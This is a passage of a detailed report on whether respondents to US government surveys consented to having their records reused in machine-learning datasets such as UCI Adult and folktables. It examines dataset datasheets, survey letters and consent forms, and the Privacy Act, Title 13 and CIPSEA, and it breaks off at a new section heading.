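# Consent, Revocation and Data Protection Impact Assessment for Public Survey Records Reused in Machine Learning

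## How a survey answer becomes training data

National statistical offices ask people about their work, income, health and homes so that governments can count the unemployed, measure poverty and plan services. They publish most of the results as tables of totals, but many also publish microdata, files with one row for each person, household or business. Machine-learning researchers have turned such files into training and test data, usually for models that predict one fact about a person, such as whether she earns more than $50,000 a year, from the other facts in her row. This is secondary use, meaning the use of data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for.

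Public use microdata are records that a statistical office has altered to protect respondents and then published for anyone to download. Restricted microdata keep more detail, and only approved researchers may work with them, under contract or in a secure environment. The two best-known machine-learning datasets built from survey microdata, UCI Adult and folktables, both come from public use files of the US Census Bureau. Adult comes from a survey that people could decline, while the folktables prediction tasks come from one that people must answer by law.

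### The 1994 Current Population Survey and UCI Adult

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households, which the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Once a year, a supplement adds questions on income and other topics. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey, March 1994 (Annual Demographic) Technical Documentation* describes the resulting file as household, family and person records from which the Bureau has removed names, addresses and other confidential information. The Census Bureau sold such files, at first on magnetic tape.

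Barry Becker of the computer company Silicon Graphics extracted the records of people over 16 who had worked at least some hours and had an adjusted gross income above $100. He dropped records with a negligible survey weight (the number of people in the population that a record stands for). Each remaining row had 14 columns, including age, sex, race, marital status, occupation and native country, plus a label for income above or below $50,000. In April 1996, Becker and his colleague Ronny Kohavi donated the 48,842 rows to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of test datasets at the University of California, Irvine. The repository's entry, *Adult* (1996), names the source only as the "1994 Census database".

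Several Census Bureau data products fit that description, and Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, had to work out which one Adult came from. Following a hint in the documentation of a sister dataset, they started from the March 1994 CPS file, which has more than 400 candidate variables, and went through Adult column by column. They accepted a CPS variable only if every row of Adult had an exact match in the CPS on that variable and all those already matched. Thirteen of the 15 columns matched exactly, and native country very nearly did. They then applied Becker's filters as far as they could and got 49,531 rows, slightly more than Adult has. The identification looks secure, but it took 25 years. Until then, anyone who wanted to know what the people in Adult had been told could not be sure which survey to look up.

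Some of the data in Adult probably did not come from survey answers. Adult's label was based on adjusted gross income, a tax concept, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's entry for its sister dataset, *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), which used total personal income instead. Interviewers never asked for adjusted gross income, according to IPUMS CPS, which redistributes the survey's microdata in harmonised form. The Census Bureau estimated it with a model that simulates each person's tax return, partly from outside sources such as tax statistics. The same model produced the capital gains and losses, two of Adult's 14 columns. Between 1979 and 2002, it filled them in by randomly assigning average amounts from Internal Revenue Service tables, according to O'Hara's *Tax Variable Imputation in the Current Population Survey*.

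The income figure that hundreds of papers have tried to predict for these people seems to be the government's estimate of their adjusted gross income, not something they told an interviewer. Researchers still feed the capital gains columns to models as if they described the person; *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) is a recent example. It is hard to say what a respondent's consent would cover for a number she never gave.

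Adult became a standard benchmark in algorithmic fairness, the study of whether models treat groups of people differently, partly because it already had columns for age, sex and race. Ding and colleagues traced this use back to 2009 and counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it by 2021. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) still lists it among the most used datasets, used in 48 studies.

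Ding and colleagues objected to Adult because of its $50,000 income threshold, not because of consent. In 1994, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in the United States, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Because so many people in those two groups fall below the threshold, a simple classifier that mostly guesses "low" for them scores 91.4% on Black people and 92.7% on women, compared with 85% overall. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold, the fairness results changed a good deal.

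### The American Community Survey and folktables

Their replacement, a free Python package called folktables, draws on the American Community Survey (ACS), which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. According to IPUMS USA's *Sample Design and Estimation in the American Community Survey*, the Bureau draws a new sample in every county each month, takes proportionally more addresses in less populous areas, mails out the survey and then contacts people who have not replied. One member of a household usually answers for everyone in it.

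The Bureau then edits the answers, filling in some missing values with estimates and capping extreme ones, so that a four-hour commute appears as 200 minutes. It takes a subsample of the edited records, called the Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021) puts the size of the subsample at about two-thirds of the responses, or 1 percent of the population for a single year. The Bureau leaves out names and addresses, swaps a small number of records between neighbouring areas and gives no location finer than an area of at least 100,000 people. The released records still contain about 250 variables per person.

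The same handbook prints a few real rows as examples. One describes a 22-year-old woman in Pennsylvania who goes to work by bus or trolley. Two other rows, for a 14-year-old boy and a 71-year-old woman, have the same household number. The 22-year-old could not have searched the file for her name to find out whether her household was among the published two-thirds.

When a researcher requests a prediction task from folktables, the package downloads PUMS files from the Census Bureau and discards the rows that do not qualify for the task. It keeps between 10 and 21 columns, replaces most missing values with −1 and turns one variable into a yes-or-no label. The process removes the links between members of a household. Ding and colleagues initially defined five tasks.

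| Task | What the model predicts | Whose rows qualify | Rows for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, working, income above $100 | 1,664,500 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | Over 18 and under 35 | 620,937 |
| ACSEmployment | Being employed | Over 16 and under 90 | 3,236,107 |
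| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Over 16 and employed | 1,466,648 |

A row like the Pennsylvania commuter's would qualify for at least three of these. Her columns in ACSMobility would include citizenship, disability, and difficulty with hearing, sight or thinking. If her income were low enough for ACSPublicCoverage, her columns there would also include whether she had given birth in the past year. Under the age limits, the 14-year-old boy should not appear in ACSEmployment. But the 3.2 million rows probably include children, because that count is about 1 percent of the entire US population, which is roughly what the unfiltered file holds.

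Folktables replaced one old extract with millions of recent records from every state, and it let researchers vary the year, the place and the income threshold. It also moved researchers from a voluntary survey to a compulsory one. Ding and colleagues counted this as an advantage because people are legally required to answer some Census surveys, so response rates are high and the sample is representative. That is a fair point about data quality, but the change is a step backwards for consent, since people who may not refuse have not agreed to anything by answering.

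### What happens to the row in a model

In their experiments, Ding and colleagues put 80% of the rows into a training set and 20% into a test set. They trained gradient boosted decision trees, a method that builds a series of small flowcharts, each fitted to reduce the errors of the ones before it. Each training row slightly influences where the flowcharts branch, while the test rows are used only to score the finished model. On ACSIncome, the model was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 63.1% for always giving the more common answer.

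Researchers now use the records in more varied ways. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) built 120 test tasks from the 2018 survey by combining the five folktables problems with three sensitive attributes and eight states. They trained their model entirely on artificial data, so no respondent's answers shaped the model itself. They then tested it on the ACS records, using some as worked examples supplied with each question and others as the questions.

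*DiffLTM* (Bhatt, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on ACS datasets of up to 7 million rows, obtained through folktables, to generate new rows describing imitation people, each with an age, a job and a wage. The paper checks for memorisation by measuring whether the generated rows are closer to the training rows than unseen real rows are. At the median, they are not. But the median is a weak test for people with unusual combinations of answers, who also have the most to lose if the model memorises their records.

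An undated *Dataset Card* also presents the five folktables tasks as plain-language questions and answers, so that a language model can attempt them.

### Who controls the record

US law tightly controls survey answers while the Census Bureau holds them. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) summarises the rule in Title 13 of the US Code, which limits the Bureau's data to statistical purposes. Broadly, this means describing or analysing groups without identifying, or acting on, the individuals in them.

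Control over survey records loosens once they are published, but intermediaries keep some of it. Under the IPUMS CPS *Terms of Use*, users may not redistribute the data without permission, except for subsets that journals require. The data archive ICPSR has a similar rule. Its *Policy on the Use of Large Language Models* explains how the rule applies to researchers who want to analyse its files with a language model, and distinguishes models that retain users' inputs from those that don't. Ding and colleagues respected the limits on redistribution by publishing scripts that fetch the data instead of publishing the data itself.

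Others have posted copies. The *folktables-acs-income* dataset on Hugging Face has almost 9.8 million rows of ACSIncome, and its description is a placeholder asking for more information. OpenML, another public repository, hosts the 2018 rows. These copies stay as they are until somebody deletes them, even if the Census Bureau later changes or withdraws its own file.

The copies carry inconsistent licences, and respondents granted none of them. The UCI repository offers Adult under a Creative Commons licence that allows use "for any purpose" with credit. Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset* has the same data under CC0, which doesn't require credit. Kenfack and colleagues mention the MIT licence of folktables, but that licence covers the software, and the survey data remain under the Census Bureau's terms.

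### Consent, notice, obligation and permission

Consent, notice, a legal obligation to answer and legal permission to reuse data are distinct, but discussions of survey data often treat them as one. Consent is agreement by a person who is free to refuse. Notice means telling people how their data will be used, without asking for their agreement. A legal obligation to answer applies to the respondent, while legal permission to reuse applies to whoever holds or downloads the data, and the respondent need not know that this permission exists.

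The Pennsylvania commuter's household was required to answer the survey and received notice with the form. Researchers have permission to download her row. Her consent plays no part in this process, and US law does not require the Bureau to obtain it. The people in Adult are a different case, because the CPS is voluntary and someone in each household agreed to the interview. It is much less clear whether agreeing to answer a labour survey in March 1994 also meant agreeing to three decades of use in testing classifiers. The licence later applied to Becker and Kohavi's dataset cannot settle that question for the respondents.

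Revoking consent can similarly be confused with removing data. A person revokes consent when she decides to end her agreement to all future uses of her data or to particular ones. A technician removes data by deleting a record from a file, or its influence from a trained model. Either can happen without the other. The Census Bureau leaves a third of ACS responses out of the public file though nobody has revoked consent, and a respondent who did revoke it would still be in every copy already downloaded. Removing her record would also require finding it in a file from which the Bureau has deliberately taken out the information that would make her easy to identify. If her answers were compulsory, there was no consent to revoke, and she would instead need a right to object or to have the record erased.

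Three kinds of official review are relevant to this process. US federal agencies must carry out a privacy impact assessment (PIA), a written review of how a government system handles identifiable data. Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation processes data in a way likely to put people at high risk. A disclosure review checks before release that nobody could identify a respondent from the published data. An internal board sets the rules for this review at the U.S. Census Bureau, according to an archived version of the bureau's *Data Protection and Privacy Policy*. A file can pass a disclosure review without anyone having considered how models trained on it might affect the people it describes.

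Ding and colleagues faced these issues when they filled in a datasheet for folktables. A datasheet is a standard questionnaire on a dataset's origin, content and uses. Its questions include whether the respondents agreed to this use of their answers, whether they can withdraw that agreement, and whether anyone has assessed the effect on them. The same questions apply to every other dataset made from survey records.

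## What machine-learning dataset documents say about consent

The datasheet is an idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a document on its operating characteristics and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for machine-learning data and wrote the questions that Ding and colleagues later answered for folktables. Of more than fifty questions, three matter most here:

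- whether the people in the data consented to its collection and use and, if so, how the makers asked them and "the exact language to which the individuals consented";
- whether people who consented got a way to revoke that consent "in the future or for certain uses";
- whether anyone has analysed the potential impact of the dataset and its use on those people, for example in a data protection impact analysis, and what came of it.

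Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also advise dataset makers to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. This advice works best when the people who make the dataset also collect the data. The Census Bureau had finished collecting the folktables records years before Ding and colleagues answered the questions, so they could only report on arrangements that someone else had made.

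The revocation question also applies only "if consent was obtained". Anyone who builds a dataset from a compulsory survey can therefore skip it, although respondents who were required to answer might have the most reason to want to withdraw their records.

### The folktables answers

Ding and colleagues wrote one datasheet for both folktables and their reconstruction of Adult, so it covers both the ACS and the CPS. They write that participation in the ACS is mandatory, that the CPS is voluntary, and that CPS interviewers obtain consent at the beginning of the interview. They link to a Census Bureau technical paper on the CPS instead of quoting the words respondents heard.

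The part of this answer about the ACS is accurate, but readers must infer that it means "no". The part about the CPS is harder to assess because the datasheet question covers both collection and use. A person who agrees at the start of an interview has not yet heard the questions, and she is most obviously agreeing to be interviewed.

A government survey respondent's agreement can reasonably be said to cover later uses too. Respondents can expect statisticians to combine their answers and study the result. Training a classifier is another way of combining those answers, and nobody reads an individual's row or uses it to make decisions about that person. Asking respondents again before each new analysis would make survey research nearly impossible.

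The argument that consent to a survey covers later research is weaker for a benchmark than for research on employment. Ding and colleagues say in their datasheet that their datasets are "meant primarily to aid in benchmarking machine learning algorithms", and they warn against basing substantive work on inequality or demographic change purely on them. A CPS respondent agreed to help the government measure work and income. Researchers who use her record to compare two fairness algorithms are not trying to learn about either, or about her. She might not mind, but someone would have to argue that agreeing to a labour survey extends this far, and Ding and colleagues don't. Much depends on what the survey notices said about research use.

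On revocation, Ding and colleagues write that they "are not aware that the Census Bureau would provide such a mechanism". This is the most candid of the three answers, though it concerns only the Bureau. They run their own package, folktables, and could in principle make it skip a respondent's row if she could tell them which one was hers. They promise that folktables will respect the ACS's retention policies. Because the package downloads its data from the Bureau, a deletion there would at least apply to later downloads.

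They answer the question about impact by saying that the Census Bureau assesses privacy risks and invests in disclosure control, and that their prediction tasks "do not increase privacy risks". They link to the Bureau's page on disclosure-avoidance research, but not to any of its privacy impact assessments.

The datasheet's answer is right if "privacy risks" means the risk of identification. Every column in folktables comes from a file that anyone can already download, and the package drops the links between household members, which would help someone trying to identify people. But the datasheet question was about how the dataset and its use might affect people, including those who are never identified.

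A model trained on ACSPublicCoverage, the task on public health insurance, can be applied to anyone whose age, disability, citizenship and other inputs are known, whether or not they were in the survey. If an insurer or a landlord used such a model to screen applicants, the Pennsylvania commuter might be turned down because of what the model learned about women like her from other people's records. Ding and colleagues clearly do not intend this, but a new prediction task makes a new inference easier, and the original file's disclosure review was not designed to catch that risk.

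The risk varies a lot between tasks. On the 2018 data, the best model for public coverage was right 78.5% of the time, against 70.2% for always giving the more common answer. For ACSMobility, the figures were 75.7% and 73.6%, so the model learned very little about who had moved house. One row among a million hardly changes a model, so if the commuter withdrew her record, its predictions about her would barely change. Individual consent and revocation therefore give poor protection against inferences about groups, which is a good reason to take impact assessment seriously even where consent has been handled satisfactorily.

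Ding and colleagues discuss impact more usefully elsewhere in their datasheet than in their reply to the impact question. In the composition section, they call attacks that combine Census Bureau data with other sources "a concern". In the uses section, they warn that some states have very few respondents with particular characteristics, such as a given ethnicity, and that conclusions drawn from so few people may be highly inaccurate. They add that testing an algorithm on such data may give only the illusion of having checked for fairness.

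### Consent across 226 fairness datasets

Folktables at least has a datasheet. To see what was typical of the field, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness datasets*, went through the proceedings of seven machine-learning and ethics conferences and a series of workshops, from 2014 to June 2021. They selected articles with words such as "fair", "bias" or "parity" in the title, and two of them read through the results to discard irrelevant ones. This left 558 articles, which used 226 datasets. They wrote a short description of each dataset and sent questions to the people who knew it best, 79 of whom gave feedback. Adult was the most popular, with 118 articles. (Ding and colleagues' count of more than 300 came from Google Scholar, which covers many more venues.)

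Fabris and colleagues found that anonymisation varies widely, from datasets that print people's full names to health records with strong protection. Adult is somewhere in between. The Census Bureau had capped its capital gains column at $99,999 to keep very rich people from being identified. Fabris and colleagues suggest that the dataset's age also helps, since old records are harder to match with other sources and less damaging if matched. They also point out a trade-off, because the datasets most useful for studying society tend to combine confidential facts, such as income or criminal history, with race and sex.

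The discussion of consent gives examples but no total, so it doesn't show what share of the 226 datasets rest on consent. The good examples come mostly from medicine and from studies that follow the same people for years and need their continued trust. The Framingham Heart Study's form has separate boxes for taking part in the examination, for use of the resulting data, for genetic research and for sharing with outside organisations. Participants in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics sponsors, also sign a consent form. The survey publishes some of its data and restricts details such as ZIP codes. So a government survey can ask for written consent and still produce data that machine-learning researchers use.

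The bad examples are mostly face datasets. Some of their makers treated a Creative Commons licence on a photograph as sufficient consent, though the licence covers only copyright. Microsoft withdrew one of these datasets, MS-Celeb-1M, after heavy criticism, but copies still circulate and other researchers had already built new datasets from it.

Fabris and colleagues judge consent by the Consentful Tech Project's standard, which requires it to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. They give the US census as an example of a survey that people have to answer, which leaves little room for real consent. The same reasoning applies to the ACS, because a compulsory survey fails the "freely given" requirement even if enthusiasm is too much to ask of anybody filling in a government form.

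Fabris and colleagues are less strict about Adult, whose respondents they call "consensual". That fits the voluntary CPS interview, but the agreement fell short of their own standard because it was not specific to machine learning and could not be reversed once the rows were public. In a datasheet they wrote for Adult long after its release, they note that nobody notified the respondents of their inclusion, and that they know of no study of how re-identification would affect the respondents. They also describe Adult's columns as self-reported, which is wrong for the capital gains and losses taken from tax tables.

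### How later documents describe the same surveys

Researchers have continued to build datasets from government surveys since folktables. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembles 15 prediction tasks to test how well models perform on people unlike those in their training data. At least four use federal survey data. The food stamps task comes from the ACS, and the diabetes and hypertension tasks come from a telephone survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the review of tabular benchmarks in *TabReD* (2024). A task on lead in children's blood joins nearly 100 files from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey.

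Gardner and colleagues explain that good data of this kind is scarce because much of it is personal, and researchers cannot scrape it from the internet as they do with text and images. Public microdata fill that gap, so survey respondents end up in benchmarks partly because other records are private. The TableShift datasets were chosen using criteria that include public availability, size and a measurable drop in accuracy between groups. The criteria do not include consent, although each source must come with documentation of how the data was collected.

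The most explicit answers about consent come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency in the same department as the Census Bureau. In *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms*, Sen, Task and colleagues (2023) present three extracts from the 2019 American Community Survey (ACS) for testing de-identification methods. The largest covers 27,254 people. In their datasheet, they answer "Yes" to the question of whether these people consented to the collection and use of their data. To support this, they write "See response above", which refers to a general account of how the Census Bureau collects and protects data.

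| Document | Survey | Did people consent? | Can they revoke? | Has anyone analysed the impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables datasheet, Ding and colleagues | ACS and CPS | ACS mandatory; CPS consent at start of interview | Makers know of no mechanism | Cites disclosure control; new tasks add no privacy risk |
| NIST datasheet, Sen and colleagues | ACS | "Yes" | "See response above"; names no mechanism | Cites earlier studies of the ACS; "no additional risks" |
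| TableShift, Gardner and colleagues | ACS, health surveys and others | Leaves conditions of collection to each source's documents | No answer in main paper | No answer in main paper |
| Entries on TableShift tasks in *TabReD* | ACS and telephone health survey | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The "Yes" is wrong, because the ACS was compulsory in 2019, just as it was for the people in folktables. Sen and colleagues may have read the question as asking whether the Bureau collected the data properly, which it did. Their revocation answer has the same cross-reference, but nothing above it mentions revocation. Elsewhere they write that the extracts have no retention limits because they are in the public domain, and that NIST will host them "in perpetuity", so in practice respondents cannot revoke consent.

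Sen and colleagues claim "no additional risks" because the extracts are a subset of a public file and so reveal nothing new, which is also the reasoning in the folktables answer. This is fair as a claim about identification. But they chose the places in their national extract because the people there are so varied, and they explain at length that people with unusual combinations of answers are easier to identify. They also plan a version with household and individual identifiers to support research on re-identification. Such research can lead to better protection, and it needs realistic data. But it is a new use of these people's records that could affect them, and a datasheet would have been a good place to discuss it.

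*Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (2022), which uses folktables to test methods of auditing models, gives a third description of the ACS. An appendix on licences and consent states that participation is mandatory by law and "therefore, consent requirements do not apply". The statement is clear about the absence of consent, but its conclusion does not follow, because a duty to answer the Census Bureau is not permission for others to reuse the answers. The same appendix says the researchers asked a consortium for permission to use its medical dataset, which had no stated licence.

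Dataset makers have given three accounts of whether this survey's respondents consented: "mandatory", "Yes" and "do not apply". The respondents' position was the same in each case. The accounts differ because the makers had different ideas of what consent means and whose job it was to obtain it. A datasheet is good evidence of what its makers believed, and sometimes of what they checked, but weak evidence of what respondents agreed to. Establishing that requires the words respondents read or heard. Gebru and colleagues caution that datasheets cannot prove even what a dataset contains.

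Details also get lost as datasets pass from one paper to the next. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), which uses ACSIncome to study how models perform on new populations, describes the full dataset as over 1.6 million records from all available years and states, but that is the count for 2018 alone. If a basic fact about size can be misreported within five years, later papers are unlikely to repeat a sentence on consent from the original paper's appendix. The ACSIncome copy on Hugging Face includes no statement on consent. Rewriting the rows as plain-language questions for a language model does not change what respondents agreed to, though it further separates their records from the survey form.

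### When dataset makers ask people themselves

The datasheet questions are much easier to answer for researchers who collect their own data. *ConfLab* (2022), a dataset on how people mingle, recorded volunteers at a conference event in 2019. Everyone signed a consent form, which the datasheet reproduces, and could withdraw access to their data for up to three months afterwards. The deadline is short, but participants could read it before deciding whether to sign.

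However, collecting data directly does not guarantee good documentation. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* compares 27 image datasets used to test fairness and finds that only four mention consent. One of the four, Dollar Street, explains how its makers obtained consent but does not list AI development among the purposes of collection. Much like the CPS respondents, its subjects agreed to provide data for other purposes, and the data was later used in machine learning.

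The closest parallel to public microdata is the Fragile Families Study, a long-running American survey of children and their parents. *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (2018) describes how its organisers opened some of the data to a prediction contest. Parents gave informed consent, including explicit permission for researchers to use their answers, and the children gave their own assent once they were old enough. Researchers who want the more detailed files must sign a data protection agreement, show approval from an ethics board and say how they will use the data. Fragile Families respondents were therefore told about research use and agreed to it, and no one can show the same for the people in folktables. Whether permission for "researchers" extends to contestants in a prediction challenge is still open to interpretation.

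## What United States respondents are told and what the law permits

US agencies must clear their survey letters and consent forms with the Office of Management and Budget. The filings are public, so anyone filling in a datasheet could quote the wording. The current versions, from 2025 and 2026, show how the government describes its surveys while openly encouraging the use of its data in AI. They are not what the people whose records are in folktables read, or what households heard in March 1994.

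### Letters and consent forms

In its letter for the American Community Survey, the U.S. Census Bureau (2025) tells households, "You are required by U.S. law to respond to this survey," and it repeats the requirement in capitals on the envelope. It also tells them that their answers will help communities decide where to build schools, health clinics and fire stations. In another letter for the same survey, the Bureau also mentions roads and health care for the elderly.

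Two sentences on the back of the letter bear on reuse. The Bureau "can only use your responses to produce statistics", and it may not "publicly release your responses in a way that could identify you". Most recipients probably wouldn't notice that the second sentence does not rule out releasing responses in a way that identifies no one, which is what the Bureau does in PUMS. The Bureau describes the result as "data for your community", which sounds like aggregate tables rather than individual records.

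The first sentence also applies only to what the Census Bureau does with the answers, not to what a company does after downloading the public file. The letter does not mention PUMS, outside researchers or machine learning. It does disclose one kind of secondary use, which is that the Bureau may combine the answers with information the household gave to other agencies.

In its Current Population Survey letter, the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) tells households that answering is voluntary and that refusing has no consequences. Interviews last 10 to 15 minutes and take place once a month for four months, then again in the same four months a year later. The questions cover employment and, in some months, income, health, education and housing. The Bureau says the results feed into the national unemployment rate, federal funding for veterans' programmes and food assistance, and the Federal Reserve's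 decisions on interest rates.

All of these uses rely on totals. A household that agrees on this basis has agreed to help measure the labour market, and the letter gives it no reason to expect that its answers will appear as a separate record in a file the public can download.

The U.S. Census Bureau's online *Information for CPS Respondents* discloses more than the letter does, listing business, the media and students among the users of CPS data. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' online *How Your Data Are Protected* says, "We present published information only in the form of statistical summaries". Taken literally, that is false, because the Census Bureau publishes CPS records for individual people, and Adult is an extract from them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics may have meant only its own tables and press releases, but the assurance comes straight after a sentence about both agencies,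 so a respondent has no reason to read it that narrowly.

The third notice comes from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which sends mobile clinics around the country. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), runs the survey. CDC's *Mobile Exam Center Consent Booklet* (2025) describes an examination of about two hours, in which staff collect blood and urine, test hearing and eyesight and, for older participants, scan bones. Participants aged 12 to 64 also answer questions in private about drugs, alcohol and tobacco. Adults sign a form that includes the sentence "I freely choose to take part". Parents sign for children, and children aged seven and over also give their assent.

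This is much closer to consent as Fabris and colleagues understand it, and the booklet also discloses more about who uses the data. CDC names federal agencies, universities and "other public and private groups". In a part mainly about stored samples, the booklet warns that data and samples may lead to commercial products and that participants should not expect to be paid for them. It also says that staff may read eye images and bone scans again "as better ways to look at these images are developed", which is the closest any of the three notices comes to mentioning machine learning.

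CDC warns that some people may use the information "to treat groups of people differently", a group risk that the datasheets for folktables and the NIST extracts omit. Its safeguard is a review of every proposal to use stored samples. The survey's public data files have no equivalent safeguard, and anyone can download them without submitting a proposal. The TableShift task on lead in children's blood uses data from this survey.

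Participants can tick yes or no to the storage of their samples. An earlier form, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey's *Home Interview Consent*, had a separate yes-or-no question on linking survey answers to other records. Neither form has a yes-or-no question about the public data file. CDC promises not to share information with "anyone who does not have permission to see the data", but this means little for the public file because everyone has permission to see it. In a brochure on confidentiality, NCHS also tells participants that the survey "publishes summary reports", an assurance much like the one given to CPS respondents.

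| | ACS letter, 2025 | CPS letter, 2026 | NHANES booklet, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people refuse? | No | Yes | Yes, and those who agree sign a form |
| Uses named | Schools, clinics, fire stations | Unemployment rate, federal funding, interest rates | Health statistics, new treatments, possible commercial products |
| Outside users named | "Your community" | Federal Reserve | Agencies, universities, public and private groups |
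| Public file of individual records | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Machine learning or AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Bureau could tell people in one sentence that it removes names from some of the records and lets anyone download them. It has published such files for decades, so they are not a speculative future use, and both letters already include a sentence on cybersecurity screening. There is still a decent case for short notices, because no letter can list every future analysis and a long account of possible uses would put some people off answering.

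### Why a lawful notice can leave out the public file

The Privacy Act of 1974 sets the minimum that an agency must tell respondents when it keeps a "system of records", meaning files on people that it looks up by name or another personal identifier. Under the clause as the U.S. Forest Service reprints it, the agency must tell everyone it asks for information which law authorises the request, whether answering is mandatory, and the principal purposes of the collection. It must also list the "routine uses", which are disclosures outside the agency that are compatible with the original purpose, and explain what happens to people who do not answer.

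The CPS letter meets these requirements but gives readers little help. For the routine uses, the Bureau refers people to a notice called "COMMERCE/Census-3, Demographic Survey Collection", which they would have to find themselves. The notice probably does not give a full account of public microdata, because a published row cannot be looked up by name. The Privacy Act largely stops applying to a record once the Bureau has made it anonymous.

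Lee (2025), in *Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force Response to the RFI*, explains that the Act requires agencies to get consent before reusing personal records unless an exemption applies. One exemption lets other agencies give records to the Census Bureau without consent if the Bureau needs them for a census, a survey or related work. Neither rule gives ACS respondents a say over the public file. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2023) for the ACS states that respondents cannot consent to particular uses of their information.

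### What Title 13 requires and forbids

Title 13 of the U.S. Code governs the Census Bureau, and Section 221 creates the duty to answer. Anyone over 18 who refuses or wilfully neglects to answer a question in a covered survey faces a fine of up to $100, and anyone who wilfully gives a false answer faces a fine of up to $500. Until 1976, a court could also jail people for up to 60 days for refusing and up to a year for lying. Religion is the only subject on which the law does not compel anyone to answer.

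The Census Bureau argues that general sentencing provisions in Title 18 have changed the penalty, and cites them in *Top Questions About the Survey*. The Rutherford Institute (2023), a civil liberties group critical of the survey, says a court might not agree. It also notes that no reports have surfaced of anyone being penalised for refusing, so the penalty may rarely be enforced. The answers still do not amount to consent, because a household that receives an envelope marked "required by law" has no way of knowing this.

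Section 9 is the confidentiality rule. It binds the Secretary of Commerce, the department's officers and employees, and local officials who help with the census. According to *Title 13* of the U.S. Code, they may not:

- use the information for anything but "the statistical purposes for which it is supplied";
- publish anything from which the data of a particular person or business can be identified;
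- let anyone except sworn staff examine "the individual reports".

Section 9 of the U.S. Code's *Title 13* bars anyone except sworn staff from examining individual reports. Each row of PUMS is a person's report with the name removed and some details changed, but an exception allows its release. Section 9 applies "except as provided in section 8", and section 8(b) lets the Secretary give public and private bodies "tabulations and other statistical materials", provided these do not disclose what any particular respondent reported. The Secretary may charge the cost of the work, which fits the Bureau's old practice of selling tapes.

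A PUMS row discloses what somebody reported, so the file is lawful only if "any particular respondent" means a respondent whom a reader could identify. Everyone seems to have read the phrase this way for a long time, since IPUMS counts six decades of free public access to census data of this kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2023) for its demographic surveys, which include the CPS, also cites section 8(b) as a legal authority. But this reading makes the legality of the whole file depend on disclosure control, because if someone can work out whose row it is, the Bureau has published something that section 9 forbids.

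Section 8(c) also forbids using information supplied under section 8 "to the detriment of any respondent" or of anyone else the information describes, except to prosecute violations of Title 13. Congress limited section 9 to government employees but did not limit this sentence in the same way. Read literally, it would cover an insurer that trained a model on PUMS and then used the model against someone whose row was in the training data.

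Section 8(c) would be hard to use that way. It has no penalty of its own, and the criminal penalty in section 214, up to five years in prison, applies only to staff and census liaisons who disclose what section 9 protects. The injured person would also have to show that her row was in the file and that using it had harmed her. Because a single row has so little effect on a model, a person like the Pennsylvania commuter could rarely show that her own information caused an insurer's decision. Section 8(c) is still the nearest thing in Title 13 to a limit on what outsiders do with published records, and it deserves more attention than dataset makers have given it.

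### What counts as a statistical purpose

Sections 8 and 9 of Title 13 do not define "statistical purposes", so the Congressional Research Service uses the definition in the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). Congress passed CIPSEA in 2002 and re-enacted it in a new form in 2019. The act protects information that federal agencies collect under a pledge of confidentiality for exclusively statistical purposes, and CDC cites the act in the NHANES booklet.

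*Title 44* of the U.S. Code (2023) defines a statistical purpose as "the description, estimation, or analysis of the characteristics of groups", without identifying the people or organisations in them. The term also covers developing methods, procedures and information resources that support this work. The definition of a related term, "statistical activities", explicitly includes developing models.

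The term *nonstatistical purpose* covers only the use of data "in identifiable form" for a purpose that is not statistical, including any that affects the "rights, privileges, or benefits of a particular identifiable respondent". Data are in identifiable form if someone could reasonably infer the respondent's identity, directly or indirectly. The word "respondent" includes the person whom the information is about, so the 14-year-old boy in the Census Bureau's example is a respondent even if an adult answered for him.

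The two definitions do not cover every use. Using anonymous survey rows for a purpose unrelated to describing groups is not a statistical purpose, but it is not a nonstatistical one either, because the data are not identifiable. Congress was mainly worried about agencies using confidential answers against the people who gave them. The definitions work well for that problem but fit published training data badly.

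Under CIPSEA, in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, an agency's officers, employees and agents may use protected information only for statistical purposes. To disclose it in identifiable form for another use, the agency needs the respondent's informed consent and the agency head's approval. Staff or agents who knowingly make a prohibited disclosure commit a felony, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. An "agent" is an outsider who has signed an agreement with the agency and works under its control, so someone who only downloads a public file is not an agent.

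US law requires informed consent for a secondary use of survey answers only when both the data are identifiable and the purpose is not statistical. Publishing an anonymous file avoids the requirement because the data are not identifiable.

### Three uses of the same rows

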